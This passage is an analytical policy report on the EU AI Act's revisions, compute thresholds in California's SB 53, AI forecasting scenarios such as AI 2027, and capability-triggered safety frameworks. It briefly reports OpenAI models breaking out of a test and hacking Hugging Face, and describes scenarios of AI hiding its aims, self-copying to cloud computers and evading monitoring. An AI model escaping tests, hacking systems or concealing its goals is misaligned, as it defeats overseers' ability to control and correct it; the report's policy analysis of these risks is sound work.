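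The Act's timetable assumed that committees and ministries could prepare faster than they did. Better predictions about AI would not have helped. The new dates depend on a similar guess. Standards bodies have 14 months from October 2026 to finish the work needed for the December 2027 start. The regulation urges the Commission to have supporting documents ready in good time, but the high-risk duties begin on the fixed dates even if the documents are late.

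A 16-month delay can also exempt some systems permanently, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes its design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, even though the original timetable would have covered it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Companies update most software often, so the exemption may end quickly for many products, though regulators and companies could argue at length about which updates are significant.

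Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law scholar, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the delay mainly bought the EU time. That is largely right about the high-risk rules, because legislators kept the list of sensitive uses and most of the duties. But if the duties were sound and only the paperwork was late, more time was the right remedy.

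The Omnibus made one substantial addition to the 2024 Act, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators cited the widespread use of these systems since the Act's adoption, including "nudification" apps, which remove the clothes from photographs of real people. The Act already banned eight practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

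Legislators wrote the new ban to apply regardless of technique. A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that. The regulation ties "adequate" to the state of the art, so the required precautions should become stricter as companies invent better ones. This leaves companies uncertain whether they have done enough, since there is no fixed number to check against.

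### Thresholds for training computation

The computation threshold is the opposite kind of rule, because a developer can compare its total with a fixed number. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they do 10^19 a second, so they pass 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. The main rules that have used such numbers are these:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
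|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk assessment and incident reports |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, on exports | 10^26 | Requirements on "controlled models" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports, plus published safety plans from large companies |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law on the most powerful AI models with those passed by New York and Illinois. All three cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

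The case for a compute threshold is that regulators cannot examine every model and need a simple way to choose which ones to examine. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that larger training runs have produced more capable models, so a large run is a reasonable sign that a model deserves attention. They want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger a notice to the regulator and tests of the model's abilities, and the results would help determine which precautions the developer must take. They also recommend that regulators update the threshold over time and use other measures alongside it.

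The EU's version is close to this design. It requires testing for models above the threshold and lets both the developer and the Commission argue for an exception.

Critics, including the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, doubt that training computation is a good guide to risk. Their objections matter most for a fixed threshold, which can cover low-risk models or miss dangerous ones.

If developers keep spending more on training, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, including some well behind the best. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold meant to single out a few exceptional models would then cover more than a hundred. Epoch AI, which has made similar projections, concludes that regulators would have to cope with a large number of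 models or keep raising the threshold. It also warns that its own counts are probably too low once the threshold is far below the best models, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

If methods improve, however, a fixed number misses capable models. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers need about six times less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Here is what that would mean for a level of ability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach today:

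| Year | Computation needed | California (10^26) | EU (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| One year later | 3.3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Two years later | 5.6 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |

A tenfold fall takes about 15 months at this rate, so the EU's lower threshold would keep covering an ability for about 15 months after California's had stopped.

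The two errors call for opposite corrections. A regulator with too many cases to review would raise the threshold, while one worried about efficient models below it would lower it. Both problems can occur in the same year, so no single threshold fixes them, and the Commission's power to change it quickly is less useful than it looks. Officials can still use computation to find developers with large budgets, who are likely to produce the strongest models first. But others may be able to copy those models' capabilities with less computation a year or two later.

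### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records for ability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The report attributes the statement to an article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a contributor quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

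California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The drafters foresaw that developers would do more of their training after the first stage. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model, although neither stage alone would cross the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic's models were below the threshold even with all stages counted.

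SB 53 calls models above the threshold "frontier models", but some of the models that advanced the leading edge of AI in 2026 were below the threshold.

Most of these models probably still came from a company the law covers. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, even one model that reaches the threshold. Anthropic's statement was only about most of its 2026 models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong thread, thinks its largest ones probably used more computing power.

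Some of a company's duties therefore depend on its largest training run, while others apply to each model separately. For example, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue might release five models in a year, one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and four with 6 × 10^25. It would have to publish a safety plan, which SB 53 requires only of frontier developers above that revenue. It would also have to publish a report with each new frontier model, but only the largest of the five would count as one. A rival with the same revenue that released four models of the smaller size and never trained a larger one would have neither duty, even if its models were equally capable.

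The effect on the EU is less clear, because a model below 10^26 can still be well above 10^25, and Anthropic didn't say in its statement how many were. The EU's threshold is lower, so the same thing would take longer to happen there. If the largest of these models used 9 × 10^25 and methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer could match it below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

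The disclosure also affects the forecast of 103 to 306 models. Kumar and Manning considered how much computation developers would use. A developer that can get the same results with less computation might train fewer models above the threshold, or it might use the saved computation to train a larger model. One company's figures for one year aren't enough to show which is more common.

According to backslashN, proposed international agreements to slow dangerous AI by monitoring large computing centres would work less well if strong models needed less computation, because small unmonitored centres could train them sooner. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If one of Anthropic's top models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, the same model would still take 10^26 FLOP, a large project that inspectors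 might notice. These figures are Nesov's guesses, but they illustrate how a computation threshold that misses many good models could still catch the first of the most dangerous ones.

Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If those models were below the threshold, the estimate was several times too high. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models a law like SB 53 covers, so regulators depend on developers to report how much computation they used.

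One response would be to replace computation with another measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

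A legal limit on loss would repeat the mistake of the computer export rules, which did not cover clusters. Kaplan also warned that developers under such a limit might turn to more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI, with outside evaluators allowed to see the company's work. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they are much harder to write into a statute than a number, and a developer cannot apply them to a model it has not yet trained.

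### Which provisions needed changing, and why

The AI Act's provisions fare differently depending on what their drafters had to predict. Some cover a list of uses, one relies on a computation threshold, and others impose general duties whatever the technology turns out to do.

| Type of provision | What legislators had to foresee | Position in December 2026 | Main reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
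| Banned practices | Which uses would be intolerable | Ninth ban added | Forecast error |
| High-risk uses and products | Which uses would be risky, and how soon standards would be ready | Same list of uses, later dates | Slow administration |
| Computation threshold | How computation relates to ability | Still 10^25 | None made |
| Duties to test models, assess risks and report incidents | Little about particular uses | In force since August 2025, as planned | None needed for the dates |
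| Staff knowledge of AI | What training would cost small firms | Weaker duty | Complaints about burdens |

Legislators' mistakes about AI itself were mostly failures to cover particular kinds of system. They left general-purpose models out of the 2021 draft and sexual image generators out of the 2024 Act, and corrected both omissions by adding text. They also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That arrangement suits products such as chatbots better than dividing supervision among national authorities. A new list that classifies AI technologies for the bodies that inspect them includes a category for emerging technologies that fit nowhere else, with AI agents as the example.

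Slow administration explains the largest postponement. Nothing AI has done since 2021 makes the duties on hiring software look mistaken, so the delay does not prove that the EU regulated AI too early. A better criticism is that legislators set a date before they knew whether anyone could prepare for it. Starting the duties a fixed period after the standards appeared would have removed the need to guess, but it would also have let slow or reluctant committees hold up the law.

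It is harder to tell how much lobbying mattered. The European Commission's first arguments for the Omnibus were competitiveness and lighter burdens on business, which companies also want. The regulation mentions consultations with stakeholders, who thought the duty to ensure that staff understood AI was too strict for some firms. Legislators weakened it to a duty to support staff in learning. They also gave larger firms some of the concessions previously reserved for small ones.

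None of this proves that companies wrote the changes. If the standards had arrived on time, legislators would have had no official reason to postpone the high-risk duties, though governments worried about competitiveness might have looked for another reason. Legislators would probably still have eased the burden on smaller firms, since late standards don't explain that change, and they would still have needed the ban on sexual image generators. The evidence of lobbying is clearer in California, where Winshell directly links the weakening of SB 53 to pressure from the industry.

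Legislators have not corrected the error about computation. The Omnibus's 47 recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, do not mention the threshold. Legislators may have thought the Commission could correct it by delegated act, or that 10^25 was still low enough to cover the models that matter. The second view would become harder for the Commission to defend each year as methods improve.

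The general duties on model developers have needed the least revision, though their record is short because the Commission could fine developers only from August 2026. The duties began without harmonised standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026. Developers instead use a code of practice, which explains how to comply but doesn't carry the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. Starting this way weakens the claim that the high-risk duties had to wait for standards, although a code for a few dozen model developers is easier to agree on than one for every company that sells hiring or credit software.

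General duties can also fail if legislators define their scope too narrowly. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mostly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the event did not meet the threshold for reporting, as Pho describes, though it was the sort of early warning the law was meant to collect. Although the duty to report did not require a forecast of what AI would do, the list of reportable events did, and its drafters expected the first serious incident to have victims. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

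## Scenario planning for AI, 2021 to 2026

The drafters of California's AI law had to guess what a serious incident would look like, and the first big one didn't fit their definition. Scenario writers also have to imagine events in advance, but nobody has to comply with a scenario, so a bad guess matters less. Since 2021, researchers and officials have published many scenarios of AI's future. Some follow a single course of events in detail, and others present several contrasting futures. By December 2026, enough of the dates in these scenarios had passed to check some of them against events and to ask whether they had changed any government's decisions.

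### A single detailed story

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote down his best guess about the next year, then guessed the following year as if the first guess had come true. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he never expected every detail to be right.

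According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where he and a team used the same method to write AI 2027, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. During 2027 its systems go from writing all the company's code to outperforming people at nearly everything, and they become able to take control. Co-author Eli Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

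A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 12 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts this and recommends stories as an addition to ordinary forecasts. He thinks the main benefit comes from writing them. The writer may find that an idea that seemed crazy makes sense at every step, or that the plot has a hole that can't be fixed. A story also gives people something definite to disagree about, whereas a phrase like "fast takeoff" can mean different things to different people.

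"Scenario" is an awkward word for AI 2027, because the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls it "a descriptive forecast", and AI 2027's authors have graded it as a forecast.

### Sets of contrasting futures

In 2023, staff at the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose several possible situations for 2030 and worked backwards to how each might come about. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps. With help from more than 70 experts, the staff listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible futures. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found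 most diverse and interesting.

This method can handle more uncertainties than a two-axis grid, and it can produce less obvious futures, such as one where volunteers and small firms have the most powerful AI. But the final choice depends on what experts find interesting, which reflects their taste as much as the evidence.

GO-Science left UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. It also left out any largely favourable future. It wrote the scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025.

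GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the first set in June 2026. The staff treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and scored each from 1 to 5. They rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Some of what goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats experts at coding and other checkable work, struggles with open-ended tasks | AI shares fall, and many young people depend on AI companions |
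| Open Frontier | Much the same | Freely available models help attackers more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks of a remote worker | Nobody can easily confirm that countries follow shared safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Most tasks of a remote worker | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental work | AI hides its aims while running critical systems |

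In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, released five scenarios in *The future of AI*. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one organisation or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario lists its assumptions and has two endings. In the one called Plateau, a leading company makes a last, enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and investors flee. In the other it works, rivals copy the method, and criminals get hold of the results. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030.

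A single scenario is easier to check than a set. If AI 2027 gives a date for an event and the event comes two years later, the date was wrong. GO-Science expects the real future to mix parts of several scenarios or move from one to another, so hardly any outcome could show that its set was wrong. But a set is safer for planning, because an official who prepares only for the rapid progress in AI 2027 has nothing ready if progress stalls.

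Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 review for RAND, recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of very capable AI the same way, and they argue that planning for a hard case often produces tools that help in easier ones.

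### How the dated claims turned out

Kokotajlo reviewed the 2021 essay with Collier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) assesses the part of AI 2027 set in 2025. The table lists eight of the claims.

| Story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 essay | The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| 2021 essay | In 2025, companies care less about bigger models and more about having them work longer, in organised groups | Largely right |
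| 2021 essay | Good AI agents arrive in 2025 after training on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research |
| 2021 essay | By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into political camps | Did not happen on that scale |
| AI 2027 | AI scores 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
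| AI 2027 | The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| AI 2027 | The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was very accurate for a story covering five years, and several of its wrong predictions were too cautious. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but Kokotajlo says billions already do. It placed the US restrictions on chips for China in 2024, but they began in 2022. Kokotajlo thinks he was partly lucky to get so many of the years right.

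The essay's clearest misses were about chip factories, which took longer to build than Kokotajlo expected, and propaganda. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo replied that he had also predicted no self-driving cars and no extra economic growth by 2026. That is a fair defence, since one bad guess about factories doesn't establish a pattern. He is less sure about propaganda, because the effect might be negligible or as large as he feared. Bot farm operators don't publish their results, so this part of the essay may never be properly assessed.

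Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction in AI 2027 into a speed, where 1 means that events are keeping to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven concerned computing power, so the two averaged by category instead. This seems reasonable, and it made their own forecasts look less accurate.

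In the story, AI's rapid takeoff starts about 20 months after publication and ends about 32 months after it. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 31 and 49 months, or November 2027 and May 2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

One of the lower scores was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. A member of the grading team explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start, not because uplift was growing much more slowly. The evidence on uplift is thin. A METR trial found that programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported coding about twice as fast.

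The authors have moved their dates back and forth since:

- April 2025: Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten.
- December 2025: a new model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), *AI Futures Model*, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had.
- April 2026: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
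- August 2026: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent of the story's. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would start between February and September 2027.
- November 2026: the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Readers easily confuse the most likely year with the median year. Suppose someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 25 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2028, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that several newspapers compared an old most likely year with a newer median, and so overstated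 how much later the forecasts had become.

Some sceptics of AI 2027 worked on the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timeline forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long as the other forecasters predicted to become a superhuman programmer.

The story will probably miss one of its targets for the end of 2026, which is for AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three working weeks, or about 120 hours. METR's estimate of the task length AI can handle at that success rate reached three hours in April. To reach 120 hours in the remaining eight months, that length would have to double about every six weeks, but METR's general trend is a doubling every 3.6 months. In February this measure was slightly ahead of the story's schedule, but that was weak evidence about later progress, because the story's curve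 climbs slowly at first and then very steeply.

### Whether the scenarios had the right driver

Of these scenarios, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay came closest to the methods that have recently driven AI progress, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He asked what companies could do once they had a model that predicts text. They could train it to chat, then let it write notes to itself, and then have several copies check one another's work. This reasoning didn't depend on trends in computing power, although he used them elsewhere in the essay. He wrongly expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, so his readers would not have expected the agents to improve fastest at maths and code.

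GO-Science considered it fairly certain that AI capabilities would grow through more computation and data, and assumed this to some extent in all five scenarios of its first set. But in one of them, Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage pushes open-source developers towards methods that need less computation. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and the big companies, which have relied on computing power, take weeks to catch up.

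In reality, the big companies built the agents themselves, and earlier than in the scenario. The scenario was still useful because an official could have used it to test a law covering only the largest training runs, and would have seen the law fail under those conditions. GO-Science noted that rules might have to cover any developer or user.

Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, is right about how AI is trained in 2026 but wrong about the results. By the middle of that year, most of its AI chips are used for trial-and-error training with automatic checkers, but the skills don't carry over from one field to the next, and progress nearly stops by the end of the year. The scenario's largest public models are trained with well over 10^27 operations, at least ten times as many as most of Anthropic's real 2026 models. In the second ending, governments ban the open release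 of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a limit that some of Anthropic's record-setting models would not have reached, and real legislators made the same mistake. The Centre's scenarios as a whole did better, because one of their two main variables is whether AI speeds up AI research, which METR thinks has probably begun.

Even recent scenarios can go out of date quickly. In GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". By October 2026, four months after publication, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The slow end of GO-Science's range now looks too slow in at least one field. The scenarios are partly consistent with this progress, because in both of them AI can beat experts at checkable work, and mathematical proofs are easy to check.

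Sarma and colleagues may also rely too heavily on computing power. They name investment, the regular gains from larger models, and trends in computing power as the inputs with real predictive value, but Anthropic's disclosure makes computing power a weaker guide to a model's capability.

### What governments did with them

GO-Science reports that departments across the UK government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies and that demand is steady. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops for the 2026 update. GO-Science advises officials to check a plan against all five futures and note where it fails, or to pick a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed now. It also suggests adding shocks, such as a safety check that turns out not to work.

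Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Staff there decided that advanced AI was coming regardless and that the open question was how the health system would use it. They therefore took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and looked at the effects on patients, staff, the care system and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and revised the scenarios.

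The exercise probably taught the participants something, but the case study doesn't name a policy that changed. The department also left out both slow futures, so it could not find out which of its plans would waste money if AI disappoints. The forecasting record is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but not to leave out slow scenarios, because including one takes little effort.

This was a paper exercise with interviews, so nobody had to act under pressure. The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise, in which people play companies and governments and talk through an invented crisis. The project values the exercise because each player pursues the interests of a role, which makes the resulting story more realistic than one writer's guess. The British pandemic exercises suggest that tabletop exercises can also test whether people know who is in charge.

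Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to a post by the AI Futures Project. The invitation shows that senators were interested, but not that any vote or budget changed.

Sarma and colleagues think officials neglect forecasts because they can't learn from an event's 20 per cent chance of happening whether a particular decision would make it 10 or 30. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how various investment or diplomatic policies would change AI progress. They think senior officials will have to order this, since it rarely happens by itself.

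### From a scenario library to a list of capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argued in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI scenarios go unused because nobody converts them into statements of what a government must be able to do. They proposed a way to do this. For example, even if officials don't know how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself to rented cloud computers, they can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

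The British system for ranking risks has trouble with such events because it requires an estimate of likelihood. It also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues instead chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This method is meant to prevent a lopsided list like the one American emergency planners used in the 2000s, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

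One scenario-planning framework defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use, and lists 65 of them. Raters first ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how well it works and how much it harms other people.

The team has tested only 13 of the 65, with at most two ratings for each, and its members did the rating themselves. A full set of ratings for 28 scenarios would take one person 65 × 28 = 1,820 judgements. Mengesha and colleagues tried language models as extra raters but think somebody must first check them against experts. They present the results as an illustration:

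- Governments could improvise very little. All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation in most cases.
- The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do part of the work.
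- Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a government that lacked one of them might fail even if it had all the others.
- Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every rule for setting priorities.

The last result held except under a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising and coordinating institutions helped in nearly every scenario but met that standard in only 4 per cent, while cutting off AI systems in use met it in 32 per cent.

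If a larger trial confirms the ranking, ministers could start preparing before they agree on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead body for each kind of crisis, and checking which officials already have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. The Crimson Contagion exercise supports the first step, because it showed that the health department was in charge of a response it had little power to direct.

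The case for the more expensive capabilities is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with GO-Science's five futures and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of them. But only 14 per cent of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, and when two scenarios suited the same combination of answers, the team kept the more severe one. The listed capabilities would therefore offer good protection if progress is fast but might go largely unused if it slows.

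### Testing a policy against a story

The AI Futures Project proposes a simpler method called scenario scrutiny. Under this method, anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interest. If no such story works, the policy probably has a serious flaw, but a policy that passes the test only meets a minimum standard.

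One of the project's examples is legal liability for AI companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep using a system it suspects of hiding its aims, or stop and let a Chinese rival overtake it. The prospect of lawsuits hardly affects that choice. The project concedes that liability might work well in a different scenario, where the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts have time to act. This is a weakness in the test, since a policy can fail because the writer chose an unsuitable scenario.

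The best evidence for the method comes from the project's own writing. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its team noticed that neither country would have the technology to check that the other had stopped. They went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and moved it up their list of current policy priorities. In July 2026 they published a long follow-up, "AI 2040: Plan A", which sets out the plan they consider least bad.

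### Objections and replies

Vivid stories can make events seem more likely than they are, as they did for Tetlock's experts. The AI Futures Project accepts that people who write a detailed story may overrate its chances, and recommends outside reviewers and several different stories. Kokotajlo adds that writing a story can lower a person's confidence by exposing gaps. But far more people have read AI 2027 than wrote it, and the earlier experiments suggest that this effect helps writers more than readers.

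Printing the probabilities beside the story would help, but the project finds it awkward to write mid-narrative that something happens "with 38% probability", and used footnotes and supplements instead. GO-Science gives no probabilities, so its readers have no guidance on how much of a budget to devote to the Take-Off scenario.

Scenarios can influence what they describe, which Sarma and colleagues discuss as a limit on forecasting. A story about an American company racing a Chinese one might persuade officials in both countries that a race is under way and that caution means defeat. It might equally frighten them into an agreement, which "Plan A" presumably favours. Collingridge's energy planners had the same problem when their forecasts of demand helped to create that demand. Nobody can rerun 2025 without AI 2027, so the size and even the direction of its influence are unknown. GO-Science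 treats influence as the purpose of scenarios, because officials are supposed to choose a future and steer towards it. That reasoning suits a document given to policymakers with instructions better than a story that spreads by itself.

The hardest objection to answer is that scenario planning doesn't oblige anyone to act. GO-Science's report states on its first page that it is not a statement of policy. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or doing more than half of AI research. When a trigger is met, officials would revise their assumptions. This is a much weaker commitment than the one for the Thames, which ties building higher walls to a set number of barrier closures. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave triggers out, so their list covers what a government should have ready but not when it should pay for it.

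The UK could work out what an AI crisis would require through its National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office led in 2026 with help from GO-Science. The assessment tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but no department is responsible for the AI work. Ministers could assign it without a new law. Until they do, it may go undone, like the unassigned actions from Exercise Alice.

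## AI rules designed to be revised, 2023 to 2026

Officials can ignore a scenario, and a binding rule can stay in force after the forecast behind it is out of date. Since 2023, AI companies and legislators have tried to avoid both problems with obligations that change with the evidence. Some developers have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a specified capability, and in late 2026 two of the largest debated a shared limit on training. California requires officials to review the definitions in its AI law every year. Under a proposal called radical optionality, governments would collect information and hire experts now, and restrict developers later if necessary.

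### Safeguards that start when a model reaches an ability

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance and link them to safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Such a model would pose an intolerable risk without strong enough safeguards. The company tests each new model, and if the model has a named ability, the company is supposed to add the safeguards or hold the model back.

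*RSPs are pauses done right*, an early essay by an Anthropic researcher, defended these commitments, then known as responsible scaling policies, against calls for a general pause. It argued that pause campaigners had no coherent policy, while the commitments were concrete enough to adopt. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause together when tests found dangerous abilities. A company with a trigger must still guess which abilities would be dangerous and how to recognise them, though it doesn't have to predict when a dangerous model will arrive.

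It is hard to tell when a trigger has been reached. In one test the Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose 4 of 20 succeed without the model and 7 of 20 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 20 to 35 per cent, but a difference that size between such small groups could easily be chance. The company can run a bigger trial, which takes time, or treat the trigger as reached without being sure.

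OpenAI reached one of its triggers in 2025, when it raised its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from medium to high. The danger was that the models might help novices, much like the Forum's example. A trigger of that kind was closer to this danger than the AI Digest's forecasters were, since many of them had been thinking about experts.

Judging whether a model has reached a trigger has since become more contentious. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and released Claude Opus 4.6 under the third. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, agreed with that decision but warned that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model. Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal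 review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including the company's own tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

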